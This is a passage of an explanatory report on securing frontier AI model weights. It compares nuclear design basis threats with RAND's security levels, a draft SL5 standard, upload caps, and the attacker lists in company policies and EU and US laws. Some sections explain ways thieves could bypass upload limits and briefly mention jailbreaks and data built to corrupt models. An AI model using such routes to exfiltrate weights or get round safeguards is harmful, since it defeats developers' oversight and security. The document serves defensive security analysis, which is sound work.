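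| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | Background checks on all employees, two people to approve any change to sensitive code, hourly sweeps for intruders |
| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Weights on physically separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards, bodyguards for senior officials and staff who handle sensitive material |

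The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and the experts largely agreed on them. SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

At SL3, even authorized staff can no longer open the file of weights directly. RAND suggests three ways to let a company's researchers keep doing their jobs. They can use software that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, run any code they like on a server that releases very little data, or work freely in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

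Certifying the software is difficult because someone could run even a program that reads out a single weight over and over until they had the whole file. RAND found that many existing tools, including popular debugging software, give full access to the weights and would fail certification.

RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access at SL3, for example to 50 for the isolated room and 20 for copying the weights. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

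From SL3 upward, RAND also requires independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It suggests two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because state attackers may have many zero-days. If attackers had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, their chance of getting through all of them would be 1 in 4 with two layers, 1 in 16 with four and 1 in 256 with eight. A shared weakness, such as one administrator who controls several layers, would raise the attackers' chances.

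RAND is more guarded about SL5 than about the other levels. It says a system at SL4 "can likely" thwart its attackers, but only that a system at SL5 could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024 it stated that achieving SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of its experts believed that SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Given this disagreement, SL5 is better treated as a goal for engineering work than as a guarantee.

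### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what a company would have to build. Its 43 controls adapt a widely used catalog from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standard is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025. The task force's technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data center companies. Version 0.1 came out in March 2026, and the task force updated the online edition in June.

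The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It leaves out many ordinary security controls, which later versions are supposed to add.

The SL5 Task Force predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that without a push, companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. One of its leaders said in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2.

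The draft's main use case is a company approaching fully automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that a model's value would then come increasingly from work inside the company rather than from sales to customers. Their design depends on this assumption because no part of the network is open to the public. A company that relied on selling access to the same model would need a different design.

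### The air gap and the weight enclaves

The design has two areas, one inside the other. The larger is the SL5 network, where the company develops, trains and uses its models. It is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

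The SL5 network contains the weight enclaves, which hold the weights and the computers that need to read them directly. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, so a researcher cannot write a new program and try it out there. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges.

Each enclave must stay within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for an enclave's limited outgoing connection must travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that guards carry between buildings. This could rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange training updates once a day on physical media, but they list the problem as an open question. They are also unsure whether anyone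 can secure long-distance links against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

An air gap does not keep out harmful data, because a model's developer has to bring in training material from outside. The draft requires a separate holding area where the developer screens all incoming material for content that could corrupt or manipulate a model. According to the draft, even the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

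### Capping outgoing data

The enclaves also have a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so a complete copy would take:

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
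| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

At the highest speed, the thieves could finish before anyone had investigated the first alarm. At the lowest speed, the security team has months to notice the theft. If it discovered the theft on day 30 and took five more days to cut the connection, the thieves would have about 19 percent of the file. Like the vault wall at Lagassi's institute, the cap delays thieves, and it helps most when somebody detects the theft in time to respond. Even if nobody did, the stolen file would be worth less after six months, since the developer may have released better models by then.

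The upload limit can be as simple as a low-capacity cable, so it still works if attackers control every computer in the enclave. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* makes this argument for the servers that answer customers' requests. According to Rinberg, a co-author of research on such limits, Anthropic has adopted them.

One megabit per second still allows roughly 20,000 English words every second, which should be ample for many internal uses. A public service with hundreds of millions of users could need far more, and a connection fast enough to carry its answers might also be fast enough to steal the weights. The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and it requires other controls where they are not. It lets each company set its own speed limit.

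RAND's example for SL4 caps the data leaving over all connections combined at 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a 2-terabyte model that averages about 25 kilobits per second, so a 1-megabit-per-second connection would be 40 times too fast. At SL5, RAND allows at most 50 gigabytes a month to leave a completely isolated network by any route, including physical media. That is 30 percent of a 2-terabyte model per year, and would equal 5 percent only for a 12-terabyte model. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such caps are useful and whether they would cripple legitimate work.

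The calculation for 2 terabytes is also optimistic, because thieves may not need the whole file. A model can work well with less precise weights, and some models might have parts that are dangerous on their own. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which cuts the transfer time from 185 days to 18.5. If thieves could compress the file a hundredfold, they would need 44 hours. Keeping copies of a model in several enclaves creates a similar problem, because attackers who broke into ten of them could take a tenth of the file from each.

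Some attacks avoid the cap altogether:

- An employee could carry out a drive, or thieves could intercept one on its way between enclaves.
- Someone could steal a copy of the weights that the company had left outside the enclave.
- Attackers could train their own model on text that leaves the enclave legitimately.
- Saboteurs could send harmful data in, because the cap applies only to data going out.
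- Research notes are small enough to get through quickly, and a 1-megabyte file would take eight seconds.

For research know-how of this last kind, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors and set five levels of protection to match.

### Buildings and chips

All of the SL5 network's equipment has to be inside what the draft calls red zones. Their construction follows parts of ICD 705, the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. Guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or 15 minutes if it is in approved containers.

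Radio shielding stops attackers outside from reading the signals that computers give off as they work. The equipment racks in the weight enclaves have their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The draft does not settle how much of this shielding is necessary. The answer depends partly on whether a company wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research.

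Weights are harder to protect on the chips that use them. A company can encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but an AI accelerator, the specialized chip that trains and runs models, has to decrypt them to calculate with them. The draft therefore treats each accelerator as a separate secure unit and the computer it is plugged into as untrusted. The chip has to decrypt data only internally, block the host computer from reading its memory, encrypt its traffic with other chips and run only signed code. It also needs protection against physical tampering.

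Existing chips offer only some of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and that commercial designs do not try to withstand physical attacks. Signed code does not fully protect the weights either, because attackers might combine approved operations into a sequence that leaks them. Chip makers have to build in security features before they finalize a design, so AI companies need to ask for them years in advance.

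### Staff checks and self-certification

The draft sorts a company's staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which are separate from the security levels. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the form that the US government uses for background investigations. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the person and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

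Staff have more obligations at higher levels. SenL-3 staff have to report foreign contacts, SenL-4 staff give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a red zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

When screening staff, a private company can consult only sources lawfully open to it, which is a serious weakness against a foreign intelligence service that has spent years preparing an agent. Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. They have not worked out how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national program to work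 on personnel security alongside hardware, software and facilities.

The draft also lets a company approve its own site. Under the draft's version of ICD 705, the accrediting authority is the company's chief security officer or the site's security manager. The draft lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

There is good reason to doubt it. The person who signs off the site may also have been responsible for building it, and their employer could lose months of research if they refuse. RAND did not require government accreditation at SL5 either, though it called for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. From SL3 upward, it required an elite outside team, with access to the system's design and code, to try to break in. Such a team can find flaws the company missed, but it cannot keep the site closed until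 the company fixes them.

Official guidance is much less ambitious so far. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (draft, July 2026) examines threats to AI data centers and gaps in their security, and gives basic recommendations.

### An isolated center for running models

The task force's design covers training and internal use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, has the narrower aim of protecting trained models while they answer requests. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities and concludes that organizations can build them now with proven technology, a clear change from RAND's position two years earlier.

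The design divides the center into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. A diode on an incoming line would let questions in but prevent thieves from sending anything out on that line. The answers still have to leave, so a diode cannot replace a limit on how much data goes out. Engineers would also check the most critical components with formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified.

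These centers would be awkward to use because they would have limited connections, software that operators could not readily change, and tight restrictions on who could enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use, and urges interested organizations to begin detailed design and prototypes. A developer would still need equally strong protection wherever it trained the model, because a thief could copy the weights there before they reached the secure center.

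## How do the nuclear method and the AI tiers differ?

A DBT and an attacker tier both describe an attacker so that others can design protection, but they differ in almost everything else.

| Feature | Design basis threat | Operational capacity tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A state's threat assessment, including secret intelligence | Interviews with experts and published cases |
| Publication | The state keeps the details secret | Anyone can read the full definitions |
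| What it describes | Motive, intention and capability | Capability |
| Arrangement | Separate attacker types | One scale, on which each tier includes those below it |
| Insiders | Their own entries, covering access and use of violence | Part of OC3, alongside criminal syndicates |
| Harm | Theft and sabotage | Theft of weights |
| Force | The operator must meet it | Someone has to choose a tier first |
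| Strongest attacker | One just below a threshold that the state sets | The top operations of the most capable states |
| Review | Every 12 to 18 months is the suggested cycle | Whenever researchers revise the tiers |

### Secret evidence and public evidence

A state can use information in its DBT that it would never publish, such as an informant's account of a terrorist cell's plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Bengio and colleagues, notes that AI developers lack the access to classified threat intelligence that governments have. RAND's interviews with six government specialists only partly make up for that lack of access.

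But secrecy also hides mistakes. When the NRC's commissioners removed two weapons from the US DBT, the public could not judge whether they were right. The AI tiers are public, so anyone who thinks $10 million is too low a budget for an OC4 operation can challenge the figure with evidence.

The tiers can be public because they describe attackers in general, not any company's defenses. A company's rating is more sensitive. The December 2026 press reports on OpenAI and Anthropic gave foreign intelligence services a hint that an OC4 operation could succeed, but did not identify the weakest defense. A sensible compromise would be to publish the tiers but keep secret how each company meets them.

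### Capability without motive

A DBT can leave out a group that clearly has no wish to do serious harm, but the AI tiers are based only on what an operation could do.

Leaving out motive helps because motives are harder to establish than budgets and can change quickly. A government that ignores a company this year may want its weights after the next model comes out. But a company can't tell from attackers' capabilities alone who is likely to attack it, so its security team still has to judge whether it is a target.

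When a company picks a tier, it also has to judge motive, meaning how much a state wants its weights. Officials who leave an adversary out of a DBT have to record their reasons, but the tiers don't require a company to record how it judged motive.

Other schemes include more about who the attacker is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes STIX, a standard format for sharing threat intelligence that has fields for an attacker's type, role and sophistication. It lists twelve types, such as criminal or terrorist, and seven grades of sophistication. These fields mainly serve as labels on threat reports, so they would not show a company how much protection it needs.

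### One scale for everyone

The IAEA warns states against merging different attackers into one. RAND's OC3 comes close to such a merged attacker, with both a syndicate's hacking skills and a senior employee's access, so SL3 includes the measures needed against either type of attacker.

Grouping insiders with organized criminals at SL3 is convenient for a company that faces both, but less so for a small developer that distrusts some of its staff and has seen no interest from organized criminals. SL2 does not cover insiders, so the developer would have to aim for SL3, which also requires security staff with experience of state-backed hackers, as well as decoy systems to lure intruders. RAND lets companies adapt the levels, so the developer could adopt only the insider measures, but then no level would describe its protection. A DBT could include insiders and leave out organized criminals.

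The AI tiers also cover fewer kinds of harm than a DBT. RAND limited its scores and levels to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, while a DBT can also cover sabotage. Sabotage may be cheap. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025), an outlet on defense and foreign policy, cites a report by the company Gladstone AI that describes attacks able to paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. Thiergart and colleagues included sabotage in their draft standard for SL5, but a company aiming for a lower level would need other guidance on it.

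### A duty and a menu

An operator has to meet the DBT its regulator gives it, and an inspector can find that it has failed. A company at SL2 falls short only if it has chosen a higher level or a customer or a law requires one. RAND described its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a company might reasonably choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research secrets.

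Letting AI companies choose their own security level suits their different models and budgets, but it also puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared US security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They found that common requirements can make firms more willing to spend on security if each trusts its rivals to meet the same standard. An AI company that chooses SL4 on its own has no such assurance, and its research might fall months behind that of a competitor that chose SL2.

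A nuclear site can meet its legal duty to defend against its DBT, though, and still be unprepared for an attacker the DBT doesn't describe.

### When the attacker is a state

A government could remove most of these differences by editing the AI tiers, for instance by adding a separate tier for insiders. The difference in how the two approaches treat hostile states is harder to reconcile.

Nuclear rules make the government responsible for defending against the most powerful attackers, whereas RAND's scale includes its top two levels because of those attackers. Thiergart and colleagues treat top-priority operations by the most capable states as the main threat to the private companies that would use their standard. They expect states to have strong incentives to acquire models that can automate AI research, or to stop rivals from getting them.

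The simplest approach for AI would be to copy the nuclear rule, which makes governments responsible for stopping other governments. That rule makes sense for a missile strike on a reactor because the armed forces may be able to shoot the missile down, a strike would be obvious, and the threat of retaliation discourages attacks.

An intelligence service that wants model weights would try to enter and leave the company's network unnoticed. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years. By then, the copy would be abroad and no army could get it back. If the law excused companies from defending against states, there might be nobody else able to stop the theft.

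Nuclear sites also face covert attacks by states, and including a cyber attack in the US DBT has not solved the problem. RAND lists US nuclear power plants and Iran's nuclear program among its examples of severe breaches that occurred despite heavy investment in security. RAND also cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure.

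However, nuclear material has to be physically carried out of a facility. The IAEA considers a cyber attack alone very unlikely to be enough to remove it, so a state that wants to steal some also has to get people past the guards. Thieves may be able to steal model weights using only a network connection.

AI companies could borrow the NRC's test and argue that nobody can reasonably expect a private company to defeat a state's best hackers. Several sources support them:

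- Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some measures at the top two levels might not be achievable without government help.
- The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that AI companies cannot secure these models alone.
- IAPS's *After Mythos*, a 2026 policy paper, finds that most frontier companies are still vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals.
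- *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, expects that security able to stop states would greatly slow research, including research on AI safety.

These are good reasons to help the companies, but not to excuse them. A company controls its own network, so it has to limit outgoing data and watch for intruders, but it cannot collect foreign intelligence or investigate a job applicant's hidden ties to another state. Nuclear rules mostly divide responsibility by the strength of the attacker. To protect weights against states, the company and the government need to divide the tasks of defending against the same attacker. Nevo's proposed national program would take this approach by developing the technology and staff checks that SL5 needs, while leaving open whether to use them.

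### A threat statement for an invented developer

Larkfield is an invented company that trains frontier models and sells access to them online. Its best model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Suppose its government applies the IAEA's method and the threat assessment describes four adversaries:

- A foreign intelligence service has 40 people and $8 million for a year-long operation to steal Larkfield's weights or disrupt its research. It has already broken into one of the company's software suppliers.
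- An extortion gang of ten has spent $300,000 over several months on breaking into technology companies. It steals data and threatens to publish it.
- An employee who administers the storage servers believes that Larkfield cheated him out of shares.
- A protest group has blocked the gates of a data center, but its members have never tried to get in.

The authority drops the protesters because blocking a gate would not cause unacceptable harm, and it records its reasons. The IAEA's form has one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed ones. None of the remaining adversaries is armed, so each gets its own column here, without the rows on weapons, explosives, and willingness to kill or die.

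| Attribute | Intelligence service | Extortion gang | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action** | | | |
| Theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage | Yes | No | No |
| **Common attributes** | | | |
| Number | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Level of funding | High | High | Low |
| Insider support | Active, non-violent | Passive, non-violent | Acts alone |
| Tactics | Stealth | Stealth | Stealth |
| Planning skills | Diversion, blended attack | Simultaneous attacks by smaller groups | Knowledge of the layout |
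| **Physical attributes** | | | |
| Pathway | Road | None | Road |
| Tools | Hand tools | None | Tools available on site |
| Technical skills | Disabling communications lines | None | Operating facility equipment |
| Contributing insider | Maintenance technician | None | Server administrator |
| **Cyber attributes** | | | |
| Software tools | Malware, tools it develops itself | Malware, standard tools | Standard tools |
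| Expertise | Social engineering, developing new tools | Social engineering, commercial tools | Knowledge of Larkfield's IT system |
| Hardware tools | Computers, routers, connections to cables | Computers, mobile phones | Computer, mobile phone |
| Ability to influence the supply chain | Yes | No | No |
| Persistence | Long term | Repeated attacks | Long term |
| Contributing insider | Outside supplier | Normal user | Administrator |

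On RAND's scale, the gang and the employee are both in OC3, while the intelligence service exceeds the limits of OC3 and is in OC4. Because each tier includes those below it, the single label "OC4" covers every attacker in the table, and Larkfield would aim for SL4.

With only that label, the security team would start from RAND's list of measures and look for gaps. It would move the weights to separate machines, ban personal devices near them, and protect the monitoring logs in hardware so that intruders cannot alter them. It would also prepare for an armed break-in, which RAND considers feasible for OC4, although Larkfield's threat assessment includes no armed attackers.

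With the threat statement, the team would have to write attack scenarios and show the regulator that its protection defeats them. In one scenario, the intelligence service hides malicious code in a supplier's software update and takes control of a server that holds the weights. The service then copies the weights out over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

The team assumes, as RAND advises, that a tenth of the file would be useful. The thieves would have that much in 4.4 hours. If the staff need six hours to notice the traffic, confirm that it is hostile and cut the connection, they will be too late. At half the speed, the theft would take 8.9 hours and the staff would stop it with almost three hours to spare.

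RAND's example of an SL4 limit, 5 percent of the weights per year, would stop this theft without that calculation. But Larkfield sells its models' answers online and might not be able to operate under that limit. It can use the scenario to find a workable speed limit, as long as six hours is a realistic response time. If staff take ten hours one weekend, the attacker will have stolen the weights.

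The calculation does not help against the employee, who already has access. To guard against him, the team would require a second person to approve every copy and would keep the access logs on a system he does not administer.

Because the statement has a "yes" under sabotage, the team has to do work that RAND's list was not designed to cover, such as checking that nobody has tampered with a model during training. The statement doesn't mention weapons, so the team could skip the extra guards. If the authority has misjudged the threat of an armed attack, Larkfield would be worse off than with SL4.

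The authority also has to decide whether the intelligence service belongs in the DBT. If it concluded that no private company can reasonably be expected to defeat 40 professional spies, it would delete the first column, leaving two attackers who are both in OC3. Larkfield could then meet its legal duty with something like SL3, and the government would be responsible for defending against the intelligence service, which had already reached Larkfield's supplier. Unless the government had people inside Larkfield's network, it would probably learn of the theft too late.

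### Where the tiers do better

The IAEA's form allows only "low" or "high" for funding, so the gang's $300,000 and the intelligence service's $8 million get the same rating. The AI tiers give everyone the same figures for money, people and time. RAND pointed out that general cybersecurity frameworks had moved away from fixed levels towards letting each organization define its own needs. Companies can then disagree widely about what protection against the same attacker requires.

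A shared public scale also makes it easier to compare companies. In the 2025 talk *Security*, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The press reports 19 months later put two leading companies at or just below SL3. Both estimates are informal, but they suggest slow progress. The public cannot make even this rough comparison between nuclear plants in different countries, because each state sets its own threshold and keeps its DBT secret.

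The tiers also suit an asset that keeps changing. A reactor poses much the same danger from one year to the next, but an AI company may train a far more capable model within months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Google DeepMind as recommending level 2 for its models that could give significant help with cyber attacks, level 3 for those that could speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. Google DeepMind adds that the whole field would have to adopt level 4.

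A state could write a new DBT for each model, but companies might release models faster than officials could finish the process. With a scale of security levels, a company can see the next level in advance and build for it. The IAEA similarly advises designing new nuclear facilities for a stronger attacker than the current assessment describes, which can avoid expensive upgrades later. Larkfield could leave room in its next data center for separate weight servers and shielded walls, even if it needs only SL3 when the building opens.

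## Which attackers do AI developers and laws assume today?

A government authority chose the attackers that Larkfield had to stop. Real frontier AI developers mostly decide for themselves which attackers to defend against, and some publish their choice in voluntary safety policies. EU and US rules so far leave most of that decision to them.

### Anthropic's list

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which attackers it assumes. Its policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the third of which, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its May 2025 report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, specifies which attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop from stealing model weights.

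| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3 |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists | Yes |
| Criminal hackers and organized cybercrime groups | Yes |
| Terrorist organizations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State-sponsored programs using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| State-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks from zero-days | No |
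| Basic insiders | Yes |
| Sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state | No |

"Sophisticated" here describes an insider's access, not their skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access, so an engineer who knows nothing about hacking could count as one. Larkfield's aggrieved server administrator would be outside the scope of ASL-3.

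ASL-3 and SL3 assume different attackers, although they share a number. SL3 is supposed to stop attackers in RAND's OC3 category, including an insider with significant access to sensitive resources.

Anthropic's measures can still hinder attackers it does not promise to stop, such as a dishonest administrator. An employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

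### Reasons for leaving attackers out

The NRC leaves attackers out of its DBT if private guards cannot reasonably be expected to defeat them. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead left out the strongest groups because the company expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model whose main danger is that it helps beginners.

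This argument makes sense for weapons, but a state might want the weights for something else, such as hacking or speeding up its own AI research. It might also lose control of its copy.

Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders shortly before ASL-3 came into use. Until 14 May 2025, its policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's history page (Anthropic, 2026). According to the change log of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards on almost any request) was more likely to lead to this than theft was. Few employees were in a position to steal the weights, so it judged that they added little risk.

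However, even if few people could steal the model, one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded copy. The argument therefore depends on such a theft being very unlikely, which gets harder to assume as a company hires more people. In July 2026 Anthropic cited its growth as a reason to show fully unredacted risk reports to fewer of its staff.

### The 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The new text has no list of attackers. Anthropic said that specifying controls for future levels had proved too rigid, and that it preferred to describe the argument a developer should make and which actors it should address. It promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that need them.

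For more dangerous models, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry.

| Capability | Anthropic's own security plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up | Research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and comprehensive logs of AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus safeguards against malicious insiders with the most access |

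Those insiders include the company's chief executive, so in this respect the recommendation is much stricter than ASL-3. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, because if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Anthropic has retreated from its first policy. It originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. Under the new version, it would delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it had a clear lead or when all its competitors had strong safety measures.

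The policy also makes the assumed attacker depend on who is bound by a credible safety regime. A developer should defend against the strongest plausible actors outside the regime, and actors inside it would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. An international agreement could then lower the security that a company needs. But a government that accepts shared safety rules might still spy on its partners, so the regime would need a way to detect theft before its members relaxed their defenses against each other.

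### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, has an appendix on weight security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, Anthropic's protections are meant to cover cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain zero-days together in new ways.

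The exclusions are much the same as in 2025, but the explanation has changed. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models would not help the strongest attackers much. According to Faisal, it conceded in the August report that its protection of its stronger models, from Claude Opus 4 upward, fell short. It added that no frontier developer could stop the excluded attackers and that it was investing heavily to be able to do so. This is closer to the NRC's reasoning about what a private company can achieve, except that the NRC makes the state responsible for the remaining attackers, and no one has that responsibility in Anthropic's case.

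The company also expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computing sites at providers whose security varies, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company makes its models harder for outsiders to misuse or distill through normal access.

The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. The redactions may be wise, since attackers can read the report, but they also prevent outsiders from judging how serious the caveats are.

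Anthropic (2026) describes its next steps in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. In May it was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security measures would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the prototype's physical security. Because it is building its own data centers, it has since added goals for protecting them. It aims to complete most of a broad list of security improvements by July 2027.

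### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind specifies attackers indirectly, by recommending RAND security levels. Level 2, which it recommends for models that help with cyber attacks, does not cover criminal syndicates or insiders. Level 4, which it recommends for models that could automate AI research, would cover a routine state operation, but Google DeepMind recommends this to the whole field and does not promise to do it itself.

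xAI's 2025 *Risk Management Framework* is simpler. It aims for security that would prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models, which leaves out states.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes the security controls the company expects for high-risk models but does not list which attackers are in or out of scope. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* does not name an attacker either. For models that cross the framework's most serious threshold, Meta promises protection against hacking and exfiltration as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition allows cost to limit the protection, whereas US law does not let the NRC consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate.

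Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that AI companies were recruiting people with intelligence backgrounds, including from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, told the press that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. This recruitment is good evidence that a developer takes the threat from states seriously, but it does not commit the developer to stopping them.

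### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not specify which attackers they must protect against. Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety and security chapter must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their security is meant to stop.

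Under the Code, a developer's goal must cover at least non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The Code also calls for background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, so a goal that counted only staff without such access as insiders would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

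The minimum list does not include states. A developer adds them only if it expects them to attack, and a developer that wanted cheaper security would have a reason to conclude that they won't. The Commission's AI Office can question that judgment, which gives the EU's approach more force than a purely voluntary policy. But the developer still makes the initial judgment, whereas a nuclear operator receives its DBT from the state.

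The Code has an exemption for models that are less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The argument is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a more capable one is free to download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

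That phrase covers everyone from an amateur to a foreign intelligence service. SB 53 does not require a company's framework to address attackers of any particular capability, so a company could comply with a framework for stopping only criminals, as long as it described its practices truthfully and followed them. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents because its own policy uses broader definitions.

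An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required more: cybersecurity protections appropriate to the risk, including from "advanced persistent threats". These are skilled attackers who keep at one target for a long time and often work for states. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 mentioned unauthorized access by "sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended law, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's, and neither law names stronger attackers.

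The laws resemble company policies partly because, as GovAI notes, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This made the laws easier for companies to follow, but it also left companies free to choose which attackers to defend against.

There is little sign of a federal rule that fills the gap. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said in December 2026 that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She would have had less reason to say so if a federal standard already required them to prepare for state hackers.

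| Document | Attackers it names | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear DBT | A detailed description, partly secret | The NRC |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | A list of attackers in and out of scope | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Those implied by RAND's levels | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No list | OpenAI |
| xAI's 2025 framework | Motivated non-state actors | xAI |
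| Meta's 2025 framework | None | Meta |
| EU Code of Practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the developer expects | The developer, above a minimum |
| California's SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | The developer |

### The December 2026 security reviews

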